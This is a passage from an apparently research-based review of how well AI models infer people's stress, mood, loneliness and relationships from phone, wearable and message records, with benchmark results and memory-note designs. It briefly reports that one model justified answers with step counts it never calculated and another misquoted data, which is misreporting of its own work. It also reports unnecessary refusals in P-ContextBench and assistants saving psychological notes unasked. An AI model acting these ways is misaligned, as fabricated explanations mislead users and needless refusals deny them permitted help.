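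Booth and colleagues also tried the easier task of classifying each person's ratings as low or high, and obtained an F1 of 0.75. This is not a much stronger result than the correlation of 0.19. Their accuracy (0.62), precision (0.65) and recall (0.89) imply that about 64% of the ratings were in the category the model was meant to detect, and always predicting that category would give an F1 of about 0.78.

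Tesserae was part of a programme funded by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. *Affect Detection From Wearables in the "Real" Wild* (D'Mello and Booth, 2023) describes how an independent team tested Tesserae and a similar project, TILES, which followed 212 hospital workers. The testers withheld the ratings of 20% to 40% of participants, and the project teams had to predict them. The goal was to explain 25% of the variation in daily states. For stress, Tesserae explained 1% and TILES 3%, or correlations of about 0.10 and 0.17. For anxiety and for positive and negative mood, neither explained more than 1%.

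Literature surveys cited by D'Mello and Booth report stress-detection accuracies of 60% to 99%. Booth and colleagues attribute many of the high scores to simplified tests, such as ones that use the same people for training and testing or leave out days with moderate stress. The blinded test did neither, so it is better evidence of how a system would perform on a new employee.

### The semantic gap

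The "semantic gap" between what a device logs and what people report experiencing helps explain these results. This gap exists even when the log and the self-report seem to concern the same thing. In Morshed and colleagues' study, workers' sense of having too many meetings had a correlation of only 0.25 with the number of meetings in their calendars. Four meetings may be too many for someone with a deadline that evening and a welcome change for someone who works alone, but both calendars show the same number.

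Workers' momentary stress correlated at 0.55 with how demanding they said their work was, but at only 0.05 with their keyboard activity. They answered the questions about stress and demands at the same moment, which probably raised the first correlation. Even so, the amount of work someone does is a poor substitute for their own judgment of how demanding it is.

Bodily signals are similarly ambiguous, since stress and excitement can both raise the heart rate. Booth and colleagues suggest that knowing more about a person's circumstances would help distinguish the two.

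Some of the inaccuracy comes from problems with the sensor and survey data. D'Mello and Booth note that wrist sensors measure variations in heartbeat less accurately when people move. In Tesserae, participants typically answered a survey two hours after it arrived, so their answers did not closely match the timing of the sensor data. They also reported high stress only 5% of the time, which left few examples for training models. Better sensors and more frequent surveys would reduce these problems but would not show what a meeting meant to the person attending it.

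### Putting the numbers into words

A language model might interpret such data better than older statistical methods because it can draw on general knowledge. Software must first turn the numbers into text. A prompt about Ruth might read: "On Wednesday she had 4 hours 30 minutes of meetings, sent one message after 22:00, walked 2,900 steps and slept 5 hours 40 minutes. She usually sleeps 7 hours. Rate her stress from 1 to 5." The software's designers influence the answer by choosing these facts and leaving out others, such as a visit from her sister.

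Zhang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features*, wrote descriptions of this kind for ten Australian university students. They computed 77 measures a day, including time at home, messages received and screen unlocks, and expressed each in a short English phrase. A week's description was about 5,000 tokens long. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted how strongly each student had felt ten emotions that week, on a scale from 1 to 5.

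Without examples, the model's average error was 1.65 points. The error was 2.51 for "afraid" and 2.29 for "nervous", which is worse than always answering 3, since that can never be wrong by more than 2. When the researchers included ten other weeks of the same student's data and ratings, the average error fell to about 0.75. But those examples also showed the model what the student usually answered. Zhang, Teng and colleagues did not check whether repeating the student's average would have done as well.

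The model's explanations were plausible but hard to test. For example, it associated frequent screen unlocks with being active and alert, and many very short unlocks with being afraid.

A smaller pilot has an even weaker baseline. Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Affective States from Screen Text Sentiment*, gave Gemini daily scores for how positive the text on two students' screens was. Gemini predicted the students' feelings much better than linear regression did, but for one emotion the regression's average error was 4.78 points, more than the largest possible gap between two answers on the scale, which is 4.

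Language models can get even simple calculations from such records wrong. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about 100 people's sleep, activity, diet and emotion logs. The questions had exact answers, such as how long someone had slept on each day of a week. The best model answered 58.9% correctly when the prompt contained the records. A system can avoid many of these mistakes by using ordinary software for the arithmetic and giving the language model the results.

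### The BALMS benchmark

*BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test on three existing collections of phone and wearable data. The models had to predict daily mood among students in Mongolia, daily stress among 16 people with fitness trackers, and anxiety among American students. The researchers tested five language models with four ways of supplying the data, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. None of the models were trained for the task. The table compares the models' average errors with those of a program that always predicted the average rating in the training data.

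| Prediction | Always predicting the group average | Claude Haiku 4.5, given daily numbers and asked to reason | Best of all 40 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (1 to 5) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Stress (1 to 5) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Anxiety (0 to 3) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Only 12 of the 120 results across the three collections beat the group average, and nine of those were for mood. The small improvement for stress is weak evidence because it is the best of 40 attempts. The stress prompt that Wu and colleagues print also includes the person's own mood rating, so that task did not rely on sensors alone.

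The group average is also a fairly weak baseline. If some people are usually more stressed than others, predicting each person's own average would normally give smaller errors.

Some models' explanations were unreliable. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote and ran code to analyse the data, it gave the same answer, 2 out of 3, for 86% of the anxiety cases. In one stress example, its code produced no output in four attempts, yet the model justified its answer by citing a "significant decrease in steps" it had never calculated. A smaller model justified an anxiety score of 3 by citing high screen use on day 10, but the figure it quoted was from day 12 and was lower than the one for day 5.

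Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was the strongest of the five. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and the mood results suggest that better models can extract useful information from the data. It is less clear how much they could improve on stress, because the models that Booth and colleagues trained specifically for that task also detected only a weak signal.

### New people and new years

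Patterns learned from one group often fail on another because the same behaviour, such as sending late messages, can have different causes. The data may also be recorded differently if the new group's employer uses another calendar system or their phones count steps in another way.

In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 282 students at a Korean university. Three groups, with a few students in common, wore Fitbits and used a logging app for about a month in 2020, 2021 and 2022 respectively. Altogether, they answered 53,139 short surveys about their feelings. The researchers trained various statistical models on the sensor data and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-stress moment above a randomly chosen low-stress one. Guessing would score 0.5.

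| Test for stress | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Later days from students in the training data | 0.627 |
| Other students in the same year | 0.554 |
| Students from another year | 0.525 |

The first score is modest and the last is close to guessing. Some of the difference between the first two may come from recognising students who usually report more stress, rather than detecting when a student's stress rises. The surveys, devices and available measures changed between years, so the fall in score does not show that the students changed. But a company applying last year's model to this year's staff would face the same mixture of changes.

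### Personal models and the person's own average

These results support training a model on each person's own history. When Morshed and colleagues added a worker's first 15 working days to the training data, F1 for predicting stress in the remaining week rose from 46% to 68%. Because this test used later days, the model could not rely on other ratings from the day it was predicting.

Personal history can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose Ruth rates her stress as 2 on eight days out of ten and as 4 on the other two. A program that always answered 2 would have an average error of only 0.4 but miss both stressful days. A personal model is useful only if it does better than a constant guess like this.

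Neither Zhang, Teng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared their language models with each person's own average, so their results don't show whether the models beat it. For models trained on sensor data, the evidence points to a small improvement. Booth and colleagues' model ranked a person's days slightly better than chance, which a constant guess cannot do. Morshed and colleagues' 68% is more encouraging because they split each worker's ratings roughly in half, so always guessing the worker's usual category would have been right only about half the time. However, their study was small, and they did not report a personalised score using only passively collected data.

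The improvement also requires workers to rate their stress about once an hour for three weeks before the model becomes useful. An employer could instead ask them once a day and use the answers directly.

Liang (2024) reports in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* that models trained to predict mood from typing also capture who is typing. A model can use identity as a shortcut to mood. If Ruth has a distinctive typing rhythm and is usually cheerful, recognising her is enough to make a good guess about her mood on most days. Zhang, Park and colleagues removed participant numbers and timestamps from their models' inputs so that the models could not look up who someone was, but the remaining data still contain the person's habits. An employer that deleted the names from its typing records might therefore still be able to tell which employee produced them.

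## Relationships, belonging and social support

Calendars and message logs also show whom a person deals with. Ruth's phone shows almost explicitly that she writes to Dina, her sister and Paul. It is harder to tell how close she is to each of them. She may write to Paul every day because he is her manager, and to a close friend only twice a year. It is harder still to tell how she experiences each relationship, since she could have dinner with Dina every week and come home feeling lonely.

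Health researchers make a similar division. According to *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk*, studies usually measure how well someone is integrated into a social network, how much support they receive, or how much support they believe is available. These measures typically correlate at 0.20 to 0.30, so even a perfect count of Ruth's contacts would be weak evidence of whether she feels supported.

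### Support received and support perceived

Received support consists of specific helpful acts, such as lending money or listening to someone's troubles. Perceived support is a person's sense that help would be available, or their satisfaction with the help they get. Dina might bring Ruth dinner twice in a busy month while Ruth still feels she has nobody to rely on. Alternatively, Ruth might be certain that her sister would come at once in a crisis, though her sister has not had to for years.

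*The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support* (Haber, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) combined 24 results from 23 studies and found an average correlation of 0.35 between received and perceived support, with individual results ranging from 0.01 to 0.64. If scores are roughly normally distributed, someone who knew exactly how much support people report receiving could place about 61% of them on the correct side of the average for perceived support. Participants reported both kinds of support themselves, so a passing mood could have affected both answers and raised the correlation. *Relationship Between Perceived and Received Social Support in Family Caregivers*, a later meta-analysis, found a weaker positive link.

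The link is weak partly because people disagree about who is supportive. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* cites a meta-analysis of studies in which several people rated the same friends, relatives, teachers or coaches. Only 7% of the variation in the ratings reflected agreement that some of those people were more supportive than others. Another 27% came from raters' general tendency to see others as supportive, and 62% was specific to the pairing of rater and person rated. Learning that everyone likes Dina therefore shows little about whether Ruth finds her supportive. The messages between Ruth and Dina are more relevant, but they don't record how Ruth took what Dina wrote.

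Someone trying to identify people in difficulty would often want to know how much support those people perceive. *Social support and psychological adjustment*, which combines 60 meta-analyses, found that perceived support is more strongly associated with psychological adjustment than received support is. But perceived support is harder to observe. Haber and colleagues cite an experiment in which observers agreed much more about how much support someone had received than about how much that person perceived.

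### Whether two people know each other

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can tell if two people know each other, a first step towards judging how close they are. It used 20-second clips from 96 recorded conversations, half of them between strangers. Every pair played the same kind of game, in which they discussed a choice such as being able to fly or being invisible. The topic revealed little about their relationship, so judges had to rely on how the two people talked.

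Some judges read a transcript, some heard the audio, and some watched the video with sound. Each format had its own panel of just over 90 people in the United States, and 25 to 35 of them judged each clip. The researchers also tested 26 model configurations from seven companies. Some configurations were the same model with different settings.

| Format | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best model | Best model, pairs who knew each other | Best model, strangers |
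|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The transcripts were of almost no use to people or models. The best model's score of 56.2% is not significantly better than chance, and the best of nine programs guessing at random on 96 clips would be expected to score about 58%. Hearing the voices helped both people and models. Adding video raised people's scores by another 4.5 points but did not raise the best model score. Of the three models that Girard and colleagues tested with both sound and video, one improved slightly and two got worse. Three models are too few to show that models in general cannot use visual information.

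The difference in performance between the best model and the majority vote was not statistically significant in any format. However, the best models answered "stranger" far more often than "familiar", whereas people gave the two answers about equally often. With sound, the best model recognised 94% of the strangers but only 40% of the pairs who knew each other.

This bias makes the model look worse at telling the two groups apart than it is. Signal detection theory separates that ability from the tendency to favor one answer. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the model would have scored about 73% with sound if it had favored neither answer.

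The bias would be a serious problem outside the test. Suppose 90% of Ruth's phone conversations are with people she already knows. With the same error rates, the model would classify only 45% of her conversations correctly, while a program that always answered "familiar" would get 90% right. A profile built from the model's answers would make her look much more isolated than she is.

Girard and colleagues do not know what causes the bias. Models might have learned that strangers are more common, but then they should all be biased in the same direction, and one audio model answered "familiar" every time. The game may also have made the players seem like strangers, since people often play such games to get acquainted.

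Accuracy varied six to seven times as much between pairs as between human judges, and people and models tended to do badly on the same pairs. This suggests that some clips contained little evidence, in which case a better model would not help much. A longer recording might help, as might a conversation in which people could mention things they had done together.

### What kind of relationship it is

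*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 607 conversations from the same collection without limiting them to one game. It tested several methods for telling whether the speakers knew each other, most of which had three copies of a model debate or compete before settling on an answer. The speakers knew each other in 72.7% of the conversations, so always answering "familiar" would be right that often. The best method reached 71.2% with transcripts, 74.0% with sound and 75.0% with both.

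The methods show more ability than these accuracies suggest. Always answering "familiar" would give an F1 of about 0.42, averaged over the two answers, whereas the best method reached 0.67. The methods detected some strangers but also mistook many acquaintances for strangers.

The methods did worse at naming the relationship. Friends made up 61.9% of the pairs who knew each other, and no method beat a program that always answered "friends". Given transcripts, the methods recognised only 2% to 11% of the family members. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.4 named the correct relationship for 41.4% of the pairs in its basic setting but for only 25.5% when it reasoned at greatest length. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on combining faint clues from across a conversation than on long chains of deduction.

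People also struggled to judge whether the speakers knew each other. On a sample of 50 conversations, they were right 68% to 72% of the time, depending on the format, whereas always answering "familiar" would have been right 74% of the time. They agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 to 0.34 on this question).

Models do better on dialogue from films. In *Are they lovers or friends?*, Kim, Park and colleagues report that models identified relationships between characters with about 75% to 80% accuracy in English scripts and 58% to 69% in Korean ones. Like scores on acted film scenes, these probably overstate how well models would do on ordinary conversations.

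Software on a real phone often doesn't need to infer the type of relationship, because a contact saved as "Mum" or a signature with a job title nearly states it. But these records don't show how close two people are, and neither do most single acts. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that the same action can reveal more or less about a relationship depending on people's other goals and constraints. If Dina drives 40 minutes to bring Ruth soup, that is good evidence of a close friendship. The soup is weaker evidence if Dina passes Ruth's door on her way to work, but the message "Soup's on your doorstep!" would be the same in both cases.

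### Loneliness from a message log

Loneliness depends on how a person experiences their ties, so a count of messages may be a poor measure of it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness*, tested this with 88 students at the University of Melbourne. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash two weeks of phone records and asked it to predict each student's answers to eight questions about loneliness, on a scale from "never" to "often", with total scores ranging from 8 to 32.

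When the model had only the message records, such as how many messages a student sent and to how many people, its average error was 9.3 points. Nearly all of this was overestimation, as the model scored students 8.9 points too high on average. That is about one step on every question, such as from "rarely" to "sometimes". Having few messages in the log is a poor sign of loneliness, because a student may see friends in person or message them in an app that the log doesn't cover.

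Records of when the phone was charging gave a smaller error than message records, 7.4 points, although they contain nothing about other people. The message records may therefore have hurt the model's accuracy more than they helped it. Adding the same student's records and answers from about ten weeks earlier reduced the error with message records to 6.2 points, but the model still overestimated loneliness by 5.1 points. The best version of an ordinary statistical model trained on other students' phone data had an error of about 4.0 points.

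### Eighty teenagers' Instagram messages

Message content should be more informative than message counts, and the study by Ding and colleagues is the most detailed test of this. Its 80 participants, aged 12 to 18, had exchanged 2.41 million messages with nearly 8,000 people. They also answered eight questionnaires about the past month, with 45 scored questions in all. The models were given only messages from the 30 days before a participant answered, far fewer than the 2.41 million total.

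The researchers used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them keep the messages on a secure system. They prepared the evidence in two ways.

- For structured notes, software ranked each participant's conversations by the number of messages, how recent they were and how much of the conversation the participant had written. A model then wrote notes on the top 25, with quotations, counts and dates, and merged them into one summary. The same summary served for all eight questionnaires.
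- For search, software looked for excerpts relevant to each questionnaire, using either the questionnaire's own wording or chat-like patterns such as "{someone} can't sleep because they keep {doing something}".

The models then predicted the answer to each question and, separately, the overall score on each questionnaire. The table gives the results for search with chat-like patterns, averaged over the ten models. The figures for random guessing follow from the number of possible answers.

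| Questionnaire | Exact answers | Random guessing | Closeness of overall score | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 38.0% | 20% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 84.6% | 50% | 87.2% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 74.9% | 20% | 91.6% | 0.27 |
| Belonging | 15.9% | 14% | 76.1% | 0.05 |
| Sleep and social media | 24.4% | 23% | 73.9% | 0.05 |
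| Comparing oneself with others | 22.0% | 20% | 83.3% | −0.14 |
| Support from friends | 28.2% | 20% | 69.4% | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | 33.6% | 20% | 74.0% | −0.23 |

The models gave the exact answer 73% to 85% of the time for discrimination, but at most 22% of the time for belonging or social comparison, however the evidence was prepared. This is partly because the questions about discrimination had two possible answers, while those about belonging had seven. Still, the models did hardly better than random guessing on belonging, sleep and social comparison.

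Models can also score high on exact answers when the questions ask about rare experiences. The questions about peers include whether anyone had impersonated the participant or broken up with them over social media in the past month. Most teenagers would presumably answer "never", so a program that always gave that answer could be right most of the time without reading any messages. Ding and colleagues do not compare their models with such a program.

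The correlations are better evidence because guessing the same score every time cannot produce them. They were clearly positive for only three questionnaires (0.27 to 0.38), and structured notes gave positive correlations for the same three (0.20 to 0.30). All three are largely about events that can happen in a chat, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. The correlations are still modest, and the highest is about the same as the one for contentment in the students' spoken diaries.

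The negative correlations do not show that the models tended to infer the opposite of the truth. With about 80 participants, a correlation must be beyond roughly ±0.22 to be statistically significant, so the two lowest figures are borderline. Averaging over ten models does not enlarge the sample, because all ten were given messages from the same people.

### Close scores that do not tell people apart

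The closeness figures in the table look reassuring. Ding and colleagues calculate closeness as

closeness = 1 − |predicted score − actual score| / largest possible error

On social comparison, the models averaged 83.3%, yet their predictions correlated negatively with what participants reported. An invented example shows how both can be true. Four teenagers have these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible error is 4.

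| | Actual score | Model's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Ben | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Cal | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Dee | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The average error is 0.65, so the average closeness is 84%. But the model ranks Amy highest and Dee lowest, when the reverse is true, and the correlation is −0.89. Giving all four teenagers a score of 3 would raise the average closeness to 87.5%.

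The predictions of the model in the example also span a much narrower range than the actual scores. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern for social comparison and belonging, where the standard deviation of the predicted scores was about half that of the actual scores. It was more than 90% of the actual value for discrimination and for talking about mental health, where the models distinguished best between participants.

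Guessing near the middle keeps errors small, but a reader may mistake small errors for knowledge about individuals. A school counsellor given a closeness figure of 83% might expect the scores to show which students compare themselves with others most, but this evidence suggests they would not.

### Offered support in the models' reasoning

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Ding and colleagues analysed 204 of these written explanations, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. In the more accurate half, the models often checked whom an event had happened to. In one explanation about discrimination, the model counted remarks about race and weight aimed at the participant but left out a remark about sexuality aimed at someone else.

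Checking the target of a remark helped less with questions about support. Offers of emotional support made up 32% of the evidence the models cited for the support questionnaire. In one case, a model cited friends' kind replies, listening and offers of practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4. The participant had reported 0. In another, a model did not count several supportive exchanges because they seemed casual or because the participant was giving the support. It predicted 0 for someone who had reported 3.2.

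Ding and colleagues conclude that models mistake the support people visibly receive for how supported they feel. They add that someone who receives many supportive messages may simply need more help.

These cases show that the models can make this mistake, but not how much of their error it explains. The researchers labelled each sentence by its function. Inferences about feelings that the evidence did not establish were about as common in the less accurate records (0.76% of labels) as in the more accurate ones (0.69%). There was a larger difference in sentences used mainly to check or correct earlier steps, which made up 37% of the more accurate records and 28% of the less accurate ones. Checking may have improved the answers, though the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

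### How far the conclusion holds

The participants came from a study that deliberately recruited many teenagers at high risk of suicidal behaviour. They may have talked about mental health more than other teenagers, which would give a model more relevant messages to use. Friends who know that someone is struggling may also send more supportive messages, which would weaken the link between such messages and feeling supported. The results could therefore be stronger or weaker for other teenagers, and for adults like Ruth.

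Stronger models would probably do better on some questionnaires. The ten models ranged in size from 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the published figures are averages across all of them. The best of the ten may have done noticeably better than the average, and the leading commercial models may do better still. But even a stronger model could not infer feelings that the messages don't reflect.

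A more serious objection is that the support questionnaire mostly measures received support, by the definitions that Haber and colleagues use. Ding and colleagues treat it as a measure of how supported participants felt, but they describe it as covering supportive interactions received. Participants reported how often a friend or follower posted or messaged to help with a problem, for example, or to listen to the participant's joys or sorrows. A few questions do call for some interpretation, such as whether a friend wrote to show that they were "really trying to help".

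The participant who answered 0 despite several offers of help was therefore reporting that such messages never came, not that she or he felt unsupported. The participant may have forgotten the offers or not regarded them as help, or the model may have misread the exchange. The questionnaire also covers all social media, so friends may have given support in public posts or on other platforms, which the models had no access to. The poor results on this questionnaire show that models can fail even when the target is a count of events, but they are weak evidence about how well models infer felt support.

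The questionnaire on belonging is a better test because its items are about feelings. Participants rated statements such as "I felt like I belong among my friends/followers on social media". The correlation between predicted and reported belonging was 0.05 with search and −0.12 with structured notes. Nearly half of the evidence the models cited for belonging consisted of expressions of affection. One model gave the maximum score of 7 to a participant whose own score was 2, based on affectionate emojis, shared activities and friends who wrote back.

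## Combining scattered evidence over time

Combining two kinds of record can prevent mistakes that a system might make with only one. Suppose Ruth cancels Thursday's dinner with Dina by chat, and a month ago she put her mother's birthday dinner in her calendar for the same evening. From the chat alone, a system might infer that Ruth is tired or that the friendship is cooling. With the calendar as well, it could work out that she had double-booked. But the model must receive both records together, which depends on how the system joins them.

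### Three ways to join the traces

The simplest method is to put every record into one prompt, in date order, so the model can see a late email, a cancelled dinner and a birthday entry together. This works for a week of records but not always for a year. *LifeBench* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of phone records for each of ten invented people. Each person's records averaged 3.66 million tokens, more than three times Gemini 3 Pro's context window.

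Retrieval avoids this limit. Software compares the question with every stored record, often by the similarity of their embeddings, and gives the model only the closest few. For the question "Is Ruth stressed?", the search would probably find the late email and the apology to Dina. It could easily miss the birthday entry, because that has nothing to do with stress. A search for signs of a state therefore tends to return evidence for that state and miss the records that suggest an innocent explanation.

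With running notes, a model reads records as they arrive and writes short statements about the person. Later, it reads these notes instead of the records. A birthday entry can therefore help interpret a dinner cancelled a month later only if the model included it in the notes before the cancellation made it relevant.

*LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods using the same model, GPT-5-mini. The study simulated two to three years of conversations between invented users and an AI companion. For each user message, the simulation first generated the user's private thought, then a message that revealed only part of it.

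| What GPT-5-mini received | Recalling past events | Unstated traits and preferences | Changes in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 31.2% | 29.2% | 54.2% |
| Retrieved passages (average of three systems) | 31.0% | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| Notes (average of four systems) | 30.0% | 28.7% | 47.9% |

The method made almost no difference to the first two scores. The larger gap in the last column may be chance, because the individual retrieval and note scores are all multiples of 1/47, which suggests they come from only 47 questions. The histories averaged about 30,000 tokens, so the comparison is also weak evidence about records too long for one prompt. A clear weakness of retrieval was that the eight records each system retrieved almost never included all the evidence for an answer when that evidence was spread over several conversations.

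Whether intermediate summaries help may depend on the model that writes them. In *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list people's interests from their real social media posts. When GPT-5.4 summarised 20 posts at a time and then merged the summaries, its F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 fell from 0.33 to 0.08 because its summaries left too little information for the final step.

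### How a guess becomes a fact

A guess can also look like a fact once a model has saved it in its notes. On Wednesday a model reads Ruth's late email and writes "Ruth is overloaded at work". On Thursday it reads the cancelled dinner alongside that note and adds "Ruth is dropping social plans because of work". On Friday it records the slow voice message as "Ruth sounds exhausted", and on Saturday it records the smile as "Ruth hides the strain from colleagues".

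By Sunday four notes agree, but the last three all rest on the first. The records behind them may be unrelated, and the model has linked them by reading each in light of its first guess. This is a different mistake from counting ten late emails with one cause as ten clues. If an assistant later plans Ruth's month from the notes alone, it will have no way to tell that "Ruth is overloaded at work" is a guess and "Ruth had a dental appointment" is a fact.

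First interpretations are often premature, even in simple matters such as taste in books. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, studied cases where a reader gave a low rating to a book in a genre they usually rated highly. In 64% of these cases, the reader rated the same genre at least four out of five within the next ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating was therefore weak evidence that the reader's taste had changed, and a system that recorded a change each time would usually have been wrong.

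Commercial assistants already keep notes about people's inner lives. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people who donated their histories. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request to save anything. GPT-4o classed 52% of the notes as psychological, a broad category that includes goals and knowledge as well as emotions. One example describes a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

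Of these notes, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said, but a grounded note can still go out of date. *STALE* (2026) treats each message as partial, noisy evidence of a state that keeps changing. For example, someone who mentions a fear of failure in a bad week may no longer feel it a month later, even though the note remains.

### P-ContextBench

The most detailed test of combining records is P-ContextBench, in which Brown and colleagues planted facts about 100 made-up people in those people's messages and calendars. Each person exchanged messages with five close contacts. The logs contained 2.5 tokens of errands, reminders and small talk for every token of evidence. The models received a person's whole log at once, so they could not miss evidence through failed retrieval.

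The 4,810 questions fell into five types. The first two cover facts from one app or from both. The third covers changes, such as whether a person still plans to move to an apartment after deciding to stay and fit grab bars. The fourth covers motives, identities and other patterns, such as the professional identity that connects one man's teaching, grant and contract papers. In the fifth, the person makes a request that may conflict with their circumstances, such as whether to skip "the little pill" for a few days. A separate model marked the answers and the evidence cited for them, and human annotators agreed with over 95% of its decisions in a sample.

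| Question type | Claude Sonnet 4.6, average score | GPT-5.4-mini, average score | Sonnet, full credit in all three runs | GPT-5.4-mini, full credit in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from one app | 94.8% | 79.0% | 84.9% | 50.9% |
| Facts from both apps | 86.0% | 66.2% | 59.1% | 22.2% |
| Changes over time | 72.9% | 49.1% | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| Motives and other patterns | 74.5% | 54.8% | 32.4% | 3.4% |
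| Requests that may conflict with circumstances | 64.2% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

Brown and colleagues take the gap between the average scores and the last two columns as a sign of unreliability. Unreliability explains some of the gap, but so do incomplete answers, because the averages include partial credit. If Sonnet's 74.5% on patterns counted only fully correct answers, all three runs would be right on 41% of the questions even if success in one run had no bearing on success in the next. The actual figure is 32%, so many of the answers behind the 74.5% must have been only partly right.

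The types of error are consistent with this. For changes over time, 81% of the imperfect answers left out a required fact about the current situation, while only 10% described that situation wrongly. For patterns, 65% left out a fact needed for the conclusion, and another 29% mentioned relevant evidence without drawing the intended conclusion. For requests, the most common error was failing to recognise the person's constraint (38%), followed by refusing unnecessarily (14%).

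Adding more filler barely changed the models' accuracy. When Brown and colleagues raised it from 1 to 2.5 tokens per token of evidence, accuracy on the three harder types went from 51.2% to 50.5%. When they replaced 30% of the filler with decoys, which resembled the planted facts but concerned someone else, accuracy went from 50.0% to 49.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. At least at these ratios, the models therefore had more trouble using the evidence than finding it. A real phone probably holds far more irrelevant material for each useful clue.

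### Why patterns were harder than single facts

Sonnet had to infer facts that the records did not state in both cases, so its fall from 94.8% to 74.5% is not explained by the difference between stated facts and hidden ones. Even for the single facts, a model had to work out an illness from pharmacy pickups, for example, and Sonnet made such inferences very well.

The harder questions also required more facts. Questions about one app needed one fact, those about both apps needed 1.8 on average, and those about patterns often needed three or more. Sonnet got full credit in all three runs on 84.9% of the single-fact questions. If pattern questions needed three such facts and Sonnet found each independently, it would find all three in every run on roughly 61% of them (0.849³). With five facts, the figure would be 44%. The actual figure was 32%, so the number of facts probably explains much of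 the fall but not all of it. The answer also had to state the right conclusion and explain how the facts supported it.

The test is also easier than real life because a filter removed clues that a checking model could not decode. GPT-5.5 generated the clues and GPT-5.4 checked them, so the remaining clues may be the kind that language models decode easily.

Motives also differ from momentary feelings. A professional identity lasts for years and can show in hundreds of records, while any relief Ruth felt at missing dinner on Thursday might show in one message or none. P-ContextBench is good evidence that models can piece together a lasting pattern from planted clues, but it does not test whether they can infer a momentary feeling like Ruth's.

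### Longer and messier records

Scores are lower on some tests with longer or less orderly records. On Cheng and colleagues' simulated year, the best of three memory systems, MemOS, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The second, Hindsight, reached 41.0%, although it scores around 90% on two older memory tests. These systems ran on a small model, GPT-5.1-Mini. The researchers also added phone records wherever the existing ones were not enough to answer a question, so this test too lacks many of the gaps found in real records.

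Some of its questions do concern feelings. One is about how a woman felt when she first looked after her neighbour's cat alone. The planted answer is that she was a little nervous and clumsy but managed, while MemOS answered that she was happy and pleasantly surprised. Hindsight, which stores inferred opinions separately from facts, answered that she was nervous at first and then more confident. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to Hindsight's fuller notes on people's states of mind, though a single example cannot show how often such notes are right.

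*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 2,000 files from real people into collections for three composite owners. ChatGPT's agent mode did best, scoring 62.8% on factual questions and 48.3% on questions about preferences, routines and similar patterns. The second figure is imprecise because, judging from the scores, there were probably only about 20 such questions per owner.

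The agent's scores depended more on the kind of records than on the kind of question. On factual questions, it scored 90.3% for a legal executive with formal documents but 31.2% for a student whose files involved many friends and informal media. Evidence about friendship and mood is more likely to be in records like the student's. When asked what the owner usually did each week for their health, the agent found real health records and described the routine of the owner's pet.

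In Zhang and colleagues' test on social media posts, models were best at recognising areas of interest that show up clearly in pictures, such as pets and gaming. Most models missed interests in food and travel when the evidence was mainly in text. On average, models named 1.5 specific interests per area, while the verified profiles contained 3.4. They were much worse at identifying interests concentrated in the last 90 days, where no model's F1 exceeded 0.12. These recent interests resemble passing states more than lasting interests do, so this result is discouraging for tracking moods.

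None of these tests included the strongest models available by late 2026, which would probably score higher. Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.4-mini on every question type in P-ContextBench suggests that stronger models combine evidence better.

### Storing guesses apart from facts

One remedy is to label each note as something the person said or something the system concluded. Monteiro and colleagues recommend that interfaces keep the two apart and let users trace each back to its source. Rules for writing notes can also help. Those in *DyadMem* (2026) forbid storing the assistant's speculation or treating the premise of a question as fact. If Ruth asked "Am I taking on too much?", the system could not store "Ruth is taking on too much".

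Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe a system that gives every note a confidence between 0 and 1. A guess about a mood, trait or hidden goal starts at 0.50 to 0.59, and the system treats it as a fact only when it reaches 0.80. Each supporting message raises it:

new confidence = old confidence + strength × (1 − old confidence)

A language model rates the strength of the support from 0 to 1. Without support, the guess weakens. For example, a guess that starts at 0.55 falls to about 0.04 after ten exchanges that do not support it.

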